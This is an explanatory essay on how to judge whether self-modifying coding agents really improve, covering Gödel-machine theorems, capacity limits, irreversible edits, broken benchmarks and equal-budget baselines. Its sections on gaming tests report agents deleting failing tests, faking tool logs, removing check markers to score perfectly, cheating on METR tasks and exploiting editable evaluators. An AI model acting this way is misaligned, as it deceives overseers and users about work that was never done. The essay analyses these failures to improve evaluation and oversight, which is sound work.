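An agent's descendants can perform well even if some of the edits they inherit are useless. One edit that the paper presents as an interesting discovery adds a function meant to resolve errors automatically. The code identifies the type of error, writes a message about what it "would attempt" to do, and reports that it attempted a resolution, but it never tries to fix the error.

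### What a perfect estimate would achieve

The "Gödel" in HGM's name comes from a theorem that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of CMP is enough to imitate a Gödel machine. At each step, the machine in the theorem keeps either a parent agent or its modified child and permanently discards the other. It then modifies the agent it kept, and repeats this until a known budget runs out. The final agent must therefore be that agent or one of its descendants. This makes the CMP of each option equal to the expected utility of the final agent if the machine keeps that option, so choosing the option with the higher CMP at every step is optimal.

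Like Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, this result follows almost directly from its premise. Someone who already knows how each option will turn out, including the effects of all later choices, only has to compare two numbers. The theorem does not bound the gap between HGM's pooled average and the true CMP, so it guarantees nothing about HGM itself.

Its assumptions also remove much of what made the original problem hard. Proofs use no budget, each modification uses exactly one unit, the test environment can be reset, and only the final agent's utility counts.

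That last assumption matters a lot if the agent works for users while it improves. Suppose one version of the coding agent solves 50 per cent of bugs and never gets better. Another solves 40 per cent for ten rounds and 60 per cent afterwards, and users bring 1,000 bugs per round. The second version solves 1,000 fewer bugs during the first ten rounds and needs ten more rounds to make up the difference. If a new language model makes both versions obsolete after round 15, the first was the better choice, even though a comparison of final agents favours the second.

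The assumption is more reasonable when a team develops agents on copies while users keep the best version so far. A weaker agent can then produce descendants without users having to rely on it to fix their bugs. The team still has to pay for the search, and the theorem's utility function leaves out that cost.

### Edits that weaken later learning

An edit can also raise present utility but make it harder for the agent to learn from data later. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*) derives a condition that rules out one form of this problem.

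Suppose the coding agent learns to predict whether a new bug report duplicates an old one. It has a set of possible predictors and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its training examples. The capacity of the set, or VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that its predictors can label with every possible combination of yes and no. The set of rules of the form "duplicate if the similarity is above k" has a capacity of 1, because a single report can get either answer depending on k, but no rule can answer yes for a report with lower similarity and no for one with higher similarity.

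If a high-capacity set of predictors can label 100 training examples in every possible way, one of its predictors fits them perfectly even when the labels are random, so a perfect training score is no evidence about new examples. If the set has limited capacity K, a number of examples roughly proportional to K / ε² is enough for the chosen predictor's error rate to be, with high probability, within ε of the best in the set. This guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it holds wherever the examples come from, as long as the new ones come from the same source.

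A self-modifying agent can replace the set itself. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that the distribution-free guarantee still holds if and only if a single finite limit bounds the capacity of every set the agent can reach under its rule for accepting edits. Without such a limit, no number of training examples is enough for all the sets it might adopt.

The proof also places all the permitted sets within one fixed family of limited capacity. Limiting each set's capacity separately would not be enough. A set with a single predictor has a capacity of 0, but an agent that uses its training score to switch between millions of such sets can fit noise as freely as an agent with one enormous set.

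The same boundary applies to edits of the agent's architecture or of the process that selects edits, because both affect the guarantee through the sets they make reachable. A better training algorithm can't restore the guarantee once capacity is unlimited. Moving to hardware with fixed memory can remove the guarantee even for threshold rules, because the right threshold may be too large to store.

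In the paper's strongest result, an agent crosses the boundary because it keeps accepting edits that expand its capacity, without end. The theorem assumes that the agent can always find an edit that raises capacity by at least 1 and fits all its current data. It also assumes that the agent's utility never falls when the fit improves and includes a bonus for capacity. Assuming this bonus comes close to assuming the conclusion. An agent without the bonus may also cross the boundary if nothing limits its capacity, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

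This agent also considers only the immediate increase in utility. Schmidhuber's target theorem includes all later reward, so a Gödel machine would reject an expansion if it could prove that the harm to later learning outweighed the present gain.

### A margin and a cap

Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a rule called Two-Gate, which accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions:

- On separate validation data, the error rate falls by at least 2ε + τ.
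- The new predictor belongs to a family, fixed beforehand, whose capacity is at most K. This cap may grow with the amount of training data.

Cai and colleagues also use two thresholds, but theirs concern failed and retained tasks.

Here ε is the most that any predictor's validation error is likely to differ from its true error, and τ is the smallest true improvement that the designers want. The rule counts ε twice because both predictors' scores can be off, so an accepted edit truly lowers the error rate by at least τ. The allowance is

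ε = c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of validation examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and c is a constant.

Because the bound covers the whole family at once, the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of edits, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine needs new draws for every confirmation test. However, Two-Gate requires a very large margin. With K = 100, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, ε is about 0.10, so an edit has to reduce the error rate by more than 20 percentage points.

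The margin also limits the number of edits. If the initial error rate is 40 per cent, the best predictor in the family has an error rate of 20 per cent, and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most ten edits.

The paper's first version also reports two small experiments. In one, a program learned to predict yes-or-no labels from 150 examples, and each edit raised the degree of the polynomial it used, to a maximum of 30. Under Two-Gate, the program accepted a few edits and then stopped, with an error rate of 35.0 per cent on test data. Under a rule that kept adding capacity, the error rate reached 40.9 per cent. The experimenters had flipped 35 per cent of the labels at random, so even a perfect predictor of the original labels would be wrong about 35 per cent of the time.

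The result shows that unchecked growth can do harm, but it doesn't test the guarantee. The experiment used only 60 validation examples, a cap of 31 and c = 0.10, which make ε about 0.075. With c = 1, no edit could have passed, because the error rate would have had to fall by more than 150 percentage points. The cap may also have had no effect on the result. If a polynomial's capacity is its degree plus 1, as the choice of 31 suggests, even degree 30 was within the cap, and the validation margin alone stopped the growth.

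The other experiment kept the set of predictors fixed and compared early stopping with continued training. Early stopping kept the difference between test and training loss small. A small difference is weaker evidence than a low test loss, because an untrained model also performs about equally badly on training and test data.

### What worst-case guarantees leave open

When a distribution-free guarantee fails, the agent would learn badly from some source of data, but it may still learn well from the data it actually gets. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern neural networks routinely work outside these guarantees, but argue that the risk builds up when an agent expands its capacity hundreds of times. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is the polynomial experiment.

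Meeting the boundary condition doesn't help much in practice either. Suppose the coding agent's model is fixed and its harness can never exceed 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. The number of possible harnesses is then finite and their capacity is at most about 800,000, so the agent can never cross the boundary. But under a standard bound, estimating all their success rates to within 5 percentage points at once takes about 110 million test tasks. A confirmation test avoids this requirement because it evaluates only one frozen candidate.

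### Changes that are hard to undo

A bad edit does less damage if the team can reverse it. Suppose an edit has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 6 solved bugs per hundred and a 20 per cent chance of losing 10. Its expected value is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 solved bugs per hundred. If the team can detect the loss and restore the old version early enough to limit it to the equivalent of 1 bug per hundred, the expected value rises to 4.6. A test before adoption gives the edit the same score whether or not the team can reverse it.

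Restoring the old code does not always undo an edit. An edit might convert the coding agent's notes to a new format and delete the originals, so that the old version can no longer read them. *EvoUndo* (2026) examines whether agents can reverse the lasting effects of their modifications, including in states other than the one in which they made them. This is difficult because, for example, an instruction to delete the third entry in a list removes the wrong entry if something else has changed the order.

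In 600 self-modification tasks, the experimenters found 197 changes that improved capability but failed this check. Conventional methods of repairing the undo procedure succeeded in none of these cases. An analysis with a deterministic oracle found a way to undo 48 of the changes in the original language for describing recovery steps and 191 of the 197 in an extended one, leaving six with no known way to undo them. Most of the 197 cases were therefore failures to produce a valid undo procedure with the tools available, rather than irreversible changes.

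Better information and a richer language helped with different cases. When the model had exact information about which parts of the state the change had affected, it recovered 38 of the 48 cases expressible in the original language. With the extended language, it recovered 142 of the 143 cases that required it. Combining the two reduced that count from 142 to 133 with one model, but *EvoUndo* reports that a second model didn't show the same decline.

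### Changes that fail in combination

Two edits that are harmless separately can cause damage together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, give the example of an agent with a rule that members of an authorised group may use any bank account in its memory. One edit adds Bob to the group in the agent's prompt, and another adds a bank account to its memory. Together, the edits give Bob access to the account.

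They tested how often this happens with edits that established methods had produced for memory, prompts, skills and tools, none of which were designed to cause harm. For each pair of edits, they ran the original harness, each edit alone and both together. A pair was eligible only if the original harness was safe and each edit alone was safe and preserved the agent's usefulness. They did the same for triples, which were eligible only if every smaller combination passed.

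| Benchmark | Failures among eligible pairs | Failures among eligible triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The rates vary so much because the benchmarks differ in their tasks and in how the experimenters formed the pairs. These rates don't estimate how often two arbitrary edits to the coding agent would conflict. The triples show that checking every pair can still miss a failure.

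Testing each candidate on top of the incumbent gives some protection, because the test covers the combination. Merging edits that passed separately, as Self-Harness does, removes that protection unless the system also tests the merged version. Even then, a test finds the problem only if one of its tasks uses the edits together. The combined harness would pass a test that didn't include a request from Bob for that account.

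Checking every combination becomes impractical as the number of stored items grows. If three components (memory, prompts and skills, and tools) hold 10 items each, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine one item from each of two or three components. With 100 items each, there are 1,030,000 combinations, and one new item adds another 10,200.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent is running. Their monitor keeps a record of items that might interact dangerously and checks an action only when the agent is using such a combination. They report that at most 1.27 per cent of combinations still failed when the monitor checked 20 to 34 per cent of proposed actions. These checks add work to every later task, and the net utility of the edits that make them necessary should account for that work.

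## When the test is faulty or the agent can game it

Fresh tasks and strict error levels protect a team from luck, but not from a fault in the test itself. Such faults come in three kinds:

- **The test measures the wrong thing.** A benchmark of Python bugs can mark every answer correctly and still be a poor guide for users who work in C++.
- **The test marks answers wrongly.** A correct fix fails because the test expects a function with a particular name, or an incomplete fix passes because the test checks too little.
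- **The agent raises its score without doing the task.** It might delete a failing test, or find the official fix in the project's history and copy it. This is reward hacking.

A team needs different tasks if the test measures the wrong thing, and better marking if it rejects correct answers. To prevent reward hacking, the team has to limit what the agent can see and change.

### Why selection finds the faults

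Suppose the coding agent produces 100 candidates whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best is probably a real improvement of about 7.5 points. Now suppose one of the other candidates deletes failing tests, which raises its score by 20 points but fixes nothing. A system that keeps the highest scorer will adopt this candidate and discard the real improvement.

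Even rare exploits can be selected if the search is large enough. If one edit in a hundred contains an exploit, a search over 100 edits has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a search over 500 edits has a chance above 99 per cent. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the selection rule keeps whatever scores highest.

The other two faults have a similar effect. If a benchmark contains only Python projects, selection favours edits that gain a little on Python even if they lose a lot on C++. If the tests expect particular function names, selection favours edits that help the agent guess those names.

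Retesting on fresh tasks tends to expose a candidate that scored well by luck, but not one that deletes failing tests, because it will delete them in the confirmation test too. Such a candidate may even receive a valid statistical certificate, since its measured utility really is higher. These certificates therefore depend on the assumption that the agent can't tamper with the evaluator. Later versions can also inherit the exploit. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety and robustness, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next.

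### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues saw reward hacking in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes invented tool calls when its input became very long. Instead of running a project's tests, it wrote text that looked like a test run and its results. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though it had run none of them. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such false logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

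The researchers asked the system to remove this fault and gave it a score to optimise. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its software wrote markers into the log. If those markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding such imitations. If it made none, it could earn another point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, with a maximum of 2.

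In a run of 150 rounds, one lineage made real progress. It improved the logging to make invented calls easier to detect, then tried several ways of handling them, such as removing them from the model's output. Its best agent scored 1.67.

Another lineage reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but its agent still invented tool calls. Although the instructions had told the agent not to change the markers, the edit that produced the score replaced the marked log entries with a new kind of record that didn't contain them, so the check could no longer detect invented calls.

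A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which programmers often make for good reasons. The edit alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the check. A rule that keeps the highest scorer would have kept the edit either way, and fresh tasks would not have exposed the problem, because the markers would have been missing on those tasks too.

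Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and they found this kind of hacking more often when they did not. But the agent still controlled the log that the check relied on, although Wei and colleagues require such records to be out of the agent's reach.

According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the problem because the system keeps a traceable history of every change. They could see in the code that the markers were missing, which they could not have learned from the score. Reading the history is practical when a suspicious agent is two edits from the original, but it would be much harder with the agents that Srikanth and colleagues found difficult to interpret.

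### Benchmarks with broken tasks

Professional benchmarks have faults too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent).

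That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors deliberately chose problems that models often failed. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed. The 362 problems they didn't audit may include more.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other function name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

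A model can pass such a test if it has memorized the official solution. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems, which suggests that those problems were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was not explicitly requested in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly when the project had added it.

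OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew this advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), while engineers in a separate review identified 249 (34.1 per cent). Some of these tasks have tests that check so little that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the most common issue for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review.

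The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If only 70 per cent are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken tasks, even if the model solved every sound one. Some of those passing solutions may be correct, but others probably aren't. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

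### What broken tasks do to a small gain

Let b be the share of broken tasks. The measured gain is then

measured gain = (1 − b) × (gain on sound tasks) + b × (gain on broken tasks)

Suppose 30 per cent of tasks are broken and a candidate scores 3 points higher than the incumbent. What this implies for the sound tasks depends on what happened on the broken ones:

| Gain on broken tasks | Gain on sound tasks |
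|---|---|
| 0 points | +4.3 points |
| +10 points | 0 |
| +20 points | −4.3 points |

If the broken tasks reject every solution, both versions fail them all. The test then understates the gain but gets its direction right, and a team needs about 43 per cent more tasks to have as many sound ones as a test with no broken tasks. The greater danger is that a candidate gets better at passing broken tasks. If it passes an additional tenth of them and improves nowhere else, the test shows a gain of 3 points. A larger benchmark with the same share of broken tasks would show the same false gain with greater statistical confidence.

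A self-modifying agent can learn to guess the names that the official tests expect if the model that proposes its edits is shown those tests, as it was in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model could infer the names from an error about a missing function, then add a rule for guessing them.

These audits don't refute the largest reported gains, but they cast doubt on small differences. If 16.4 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench tasks were also flawed, an agent that went from failing every flawed task to passing every one would gain about 16 points, while the reported gain was 30. The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60, and at the same rate about ten of those 60 tasks would be flawed.

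Flawed tasks matter most for strong agents, which have already solved most of the easier tasks. If no agent could pass the 82 problems without prior knowledge of the answers, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified without that knowledge would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent when OpenAI released its audit.

A team can reduce the problem by having engineers inspect only the tasks on which the incumbent's and candidate's results differ. If results differ on 22 per cent of 500 tasks, the engineers inspect 110. This can expose a false gain, but it will miss cases in which both versions pass and only one has fixed the bug.

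### One model, three time horizons

Even when testers detect cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve before publication. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

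| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle estimate. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts also removed the data for several long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that these were among the most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

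Each way of scoring cheating can mislead if we read the result as a measure of ability. Counting it as failure ignores that the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success treats exploiting a loophole as solving the task. Discarding the attempts is reasonable only if the model would do about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is hard. All three methods count undetected cheating as success.

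METR was measuring a fixed model, but the choice of how to score cheating could also decide whether a self-modifying agent adopts a change. Suppose the incumbent solves 50 of 100 bugs and never cheats, while the candidate solves 46, cheats on 14 and fails 40. The candidate scores 46 per cent and loses if cheating counts as failure, but scores 60 per cent and wins if it counts as success. If the team discards the 14 cheating attempts, the candidate scores 53 per cent (46 of 86) and still wins.

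Net utility should measure what users receive. A user whose bug remains unfixed gains nothing from a passed test, so the team should value cheating no higher than failure. It may deserve a lower value, since a user who believes a false report of success may deploy the faulty code.

### Letting the evaluator change

A faulty test has to change at some point, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. But if the agent can edit its own evaluator, weakening it may be the easiest way to get a higher score.

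Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, let an agent repair its evaluator under the control of a second evaluator that it couldn't edit. In one task, the agent had to place circles in a square without overlaps. The editable evaluator at first didn't check whether the circles overlapped or stayed inside the square, and the agent soon submitted an arrangement that scored 35.46 on it but 0 on the protected evaluator.

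The system recorded this mismatch and accepted an edit to the evaluator that added both checks. Later, the agent found that the repaired evaluator still allowed tiny overlaps, and it again received a positive score for an arrangement that the protected evaluator rejected. A second repair set the tolerance to the level the task required. The agent finally reached a valid score of 2.635983, equal to the best result Luo and colleagues cite for the problem.

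An edit to the evaluator had to fix more of the recorded mismatches without breaking cases that were already right. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this shows agreement only on the cases seen so far. The second exploit had always been possible, but no earlier solution had revealed it. Their method also needs a protected evaluator that is always correct. Geometry provides one, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an edit to the coding agent will benefit its users.

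Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go further and let evaluators evolve alongside the agents they judge. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors adapt too. In the paper-writing experiments, one agent writes papers and another reviews them. The search works as follows:

1. It divides the run into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer judges all the writers' papers.
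2. Meanwhile, the system produces new reviewers and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of human-written papers with known decisions to accept or reject.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the frozen one only if it has a better score under the replacement rule. In the basic version, this score depends on the anchor alone.
4. After a replacement, the system erases all scores that depended on the old reviewer, because a difference between scores from two reviewers doesn't measure an improvement in the writer.

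The agents can edit the code of both writers and reviewers, but not the program that scores them and runs the search.

In one experiment without replacement, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it agreed with the human decisions on only 78 per cent of the anchor papers. With replacements, the final reviewer was more accurate on the anchor papers but still accepted about 90 per cent of its writer's papers. These acceptance rates don't show which writer was better, because they come from different reviewers.

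A panel of four automatic reviewers provides a better comparison. On average, they accepted 38.8 per cent of the Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8 per cent of those from a search with a fixed evaluator and a similar budget. One reviewer came from the Red Queen system, but the advantage remains without it, at 42.0 per cent to 25.7 per cent. However, no human experts judged these papers, and the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 2 per cent of the Red Queen writer's papers and another 81 per cent.

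Evidence from tasks with firmer scores is weaker. On a coding benchmark, the system solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1 per cent), and the fixed-evaluator search solved 21 (75.0 per cent). When the system evolved graders for mathematical proofs, the best one matched human grades on 67.3 per cent of 548 items. Two comparison runs that never replaced the evaluator produced graders that matched on 65.7 and 56.0 per cent.

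### What the anchor can't check

Iacob and colleagues prove that each replacement under the basic rule raises accuracy on the anchor if the system tests every reviewer on the whole anchor. Higher accuracy on the anchor doesn't guarantee better judgement of other papers. The validation anchor contains only 100 papers, and choosing the best of many reviewers inflates the winner's score just as it inflates an agent's selection score.

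The anchor also differs from what the reviewer judges during the search, because its papers are by people rather than AI agents. In a separate test, the reviewer that agreed most often with human decisions (88 per cent) accepted 45 per cent of the human papers but between 64 and 86 per cent of the AI papers. High accuracy on the anchor therefore didn't rule out a bias towards papers by AI agents.

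To counter this bias, the system collects the AI papers that a replaced reviewer accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. Agreement with human decisions makes up three quarters of a reviewer's score, and rejecting these papers makes up the rest. The resulting reviewer accepted human and AI papers at similar rates of around 30 per cent, but its accuracy on human papers was 80 per cent.

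Equal acceptance rates are right only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody knows whether they are without human judgements of the AI papers. The penalty therefore adds the designers' assumption of equal quality to the ground truth. Iacob and colleagues recognise that a weak or biased anchor lets the evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to the distinctions it already contains, so further improvement needs an additional objective.

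### Who judges a new evaluator?

Judging a new evaluator requires a standard, and the old evaluator is a poor one. Suppose the coding agent's test gives the wrong verdict on 30 per cent of fixes. A corrected test would match its verdicts only 70 per cent of the time, while an exact copy would match them every time, so the copy would score higher. The new evaluator cannot be its own standard either, because it would get a perfect score whatever its faults. The standard has to come from somewhere else, but it may be faulty too, and checking it requires another standard.

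The Red Queen Gödel Machine and Luo and colleagues' system both stop this regress by letting one evaluator change while keeping another fixed above it. The fixed evaluator is the anchor in the first system and the protected evaluator in the second. The benchmark audits stopped at the judgement of engineers, who are also fallible. The engineers counted 49 more broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro than were found in the agent-assisted review.

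If the agent cannot modify the final evaluator, it cannot raise its score by lowering the standard, though the evaluator may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest but that the system cannot modify. Logs can be altered, as happened in their experiment, so this part would need its own trustworthy record of what the agent did.

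People outside the loop can still correct a protected evaluator between rounds. They then have to run the incumbent and the candidate again, because the old scores came from a different test. They should also retest previously adopted changes, since some may have passed only because the test was faulty.

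## Costs, fair comparisons and real output

A sound test can show that a candidate beats the incumbent, but not that self-modification was the best use of the money. With the same budget, a team could have run the old agent several times on each bug, switched to a better model, or tried random edits and kept the best one. If one of these would have produced a larger gain, adopting the change has negative net utility relative to that alternative, even if the agent improved.

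### Matching the budget

An equal-budget comparison gives the unmodified agent, or a simple search, the same money, computing and test feedback as self-modification. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rewrite AI training code, makes this comparison strictly. It runs the original code for the same twelve hours on the same hardware and scores the result with the same evaluator, so extra resources can't explain a difference.

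Test feedback, meaning information about whether an attempt passed, matters as much as money. Suppose the coding agent's incumbent solves 50 per cent of bugs, and a candidate solves 56 per cent but makes twice as many model calls. For the same price, the incumbent could try each bug twice. If it has an 80 per cent chance on half of the bugs and a 20 per cent chance on the rest, at least one of the two attempts will succeed on 66 per cent of bugs. Repeated attempts therefore beat the candidate by 10 points if a test can recognise a correct fix. Without such a test, the team has to pick one of the two attempts at random and solves only 50 per cent of bugs on average.

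Unlike the computing used on each task, the computing used for the search is spread over all later tasks. If a search uses as much computing as 10,000 attempts, the same computing could allow 100 more attempts at each of 100 bugs. Spread over 100,000 bugs, it would allow only one more attempt for every ten bugs. Repeated attempts are therefore hard to beat on a small benchmark, but an edit that really helps is more likely to beat them over years of use.

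*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) applies this accounting to question-answering agents designed by a language model. It gives the total cost of an agent as

C₀ + n × C

where C₀ is the cost of designing the agent, C is the cost per question and n is the number of questions. The designed agents cost more per question than the ready-made ones, so they had to make up for it with more correct answers. On DROP and MMLU, two question-answering benchmarks, the best result was a lower cost per correct answer after about 15,000 questions.

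Some agents never break even. Suppose an old agent costs 1 cent per question and answers 60 per cent correctly. A new one costs 30 dollars to design and 1.1 cents per question, and answers 75 per cent correctly. It breaks even after 20,000 questions, when both agents have cost 1.67 cents per correct answer. If the new agent cost 1.3 cents per question, it would never break even, because each correct answer would cost 1.73 cents before counting the design cost.

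### Repeated attempts against an evolving harness

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared four ways to use five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement uses each attempt to improve the next.
- Harness evolution revises one harness for all tasks over five rounds.
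- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

All four started with the same minimal harness, which gave the model a single command-line tool. The table shows average success rates for three models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on terminal work. The first column covers runs in which the methods received no test results. The second covers runs in which they did, and there a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

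| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution came last among the four methods in both columns. In the second column, it trailed parallel sampling by fewer than three tasks, which could be chance. A comparison with the initial harness alone would have shown a gain of more than 11 points, nearly all of it from having five attempts. With one attempt per task, the evolved harness solved 69.7 per cent.

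A team can reuse an evolved harness, whereas it has to pay for repeated attempts on every new task, so evolving a harness could be worth the cost if it improves results on new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether it does by evolving harnesses on 45 tasks, selecting one on 10 others and testing it on the remaining 34. The initial and evolved harnesses had the same average success rate, 63.2 per cent. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of a gain, though with so few tasks it could have missed one of several percentage points.

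Changing the harness did help in long computer games. In ARC-AGI-3, players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and their scores depend on how efficiently they act compared with people. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave agents 2,000 actions on its 25 public games. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could revise its whole harness during play scored 77.5, while refinement with a fixed harness scored 43.3. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Agents that could revise only their memory scored 59.3 and 25.9, so more than half of each gain came from other changes, such as new tools.

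A limit on actions doesn't limit the model calls between them, so this experiment controls for game experience better than for spending. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the limit was twelve hours of real time. The average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, and revising the harness helped in seven of the ten game-model pairs. In both experiments, the agents adapted to one game at a time, so the scores don't show whether their changes would help in the next game.

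*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) also reports large gains in games. A fixed DeepSeek model rewrote its own harness and gained between 15.0 and 39.3 percentage points over the initial harness in four environments, but gained nothing in NLE, which was too hard for it. On unseen variants of two puzzles, the best test scores were 98 and 100 per cent. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning during play but left it on while the model rewrote the harness. The gains therefore don't show whether spending the same compute on reasoning during play would have helped more.

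### Splitting a gain into its sources

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of a gain comes from additional computing and how much from shortcuts that only work on the benchmark. They ran two more versions of each agent. One was the original harness with as much computing per task as the evolved harness used. If the evolved harness made ten times as many model calls, for example, the original could run ten times and take a majority vote. The other was the evolved harness without the shortcuts that an AI auditor had found, subject to human review. With S for the score on the search tasks, the gain has three parts:

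- extra computing = S(original with more computing) − S(original)
- overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)
- remainder = S(evolved without shortcuts) − S(original with more computing)

Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 had a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54 per cent of the gain and extra computing for 14 per cent. Neither accounted for the remaining 32 per cent or so.

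In LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search had the same general statement as an option, and it was always correct. All three search methods found this shortcut. A held-out test didn't expose it because the held-out questions had the same flaw. One small model with an evolved harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had this option, but only 22 of the other 71.

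In ALFWorld, a simulated household, one search replaced the language model with a 503-line program that solved every task used in the search. Ding and colleagues attribute the whole gain to overfitting, which makes sense if the aim is a more capable agent. But a program that solves these tasks without model fees could have very high net utility for someone whose tasks all resemble them.

The remainder was largest on SWE-bench Verified, at 54 to 100 per cent of each significant gain, but it is only an upper bound on real improvement. All the scores in the calculation come from the search tasks, so the remainder also includes luck in selecting the winner. In two of the cases where the remainder was 100 per cent, the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

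### Random search and simple votes

Even when a search finds something useful, a simpler search might have found it too. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this for code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a search procedure decides which ones to build on. The simplest alternative asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best. A sequential version shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully.

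*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gives the full results for nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, with a budget of 20 dollars per method for each problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate code evolution system, on four problems, and the sequential version did so on six. The 2025 abstracts reported higher counts, with eight of nine for random sampling in one and seven of nine for the sequential version in another. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem in the 2026 comparison, so the exact counts mean little, but its complexity had no clear benefit.

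Human input made more difference. ShinkaEvolve found a known good circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower is better, search had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

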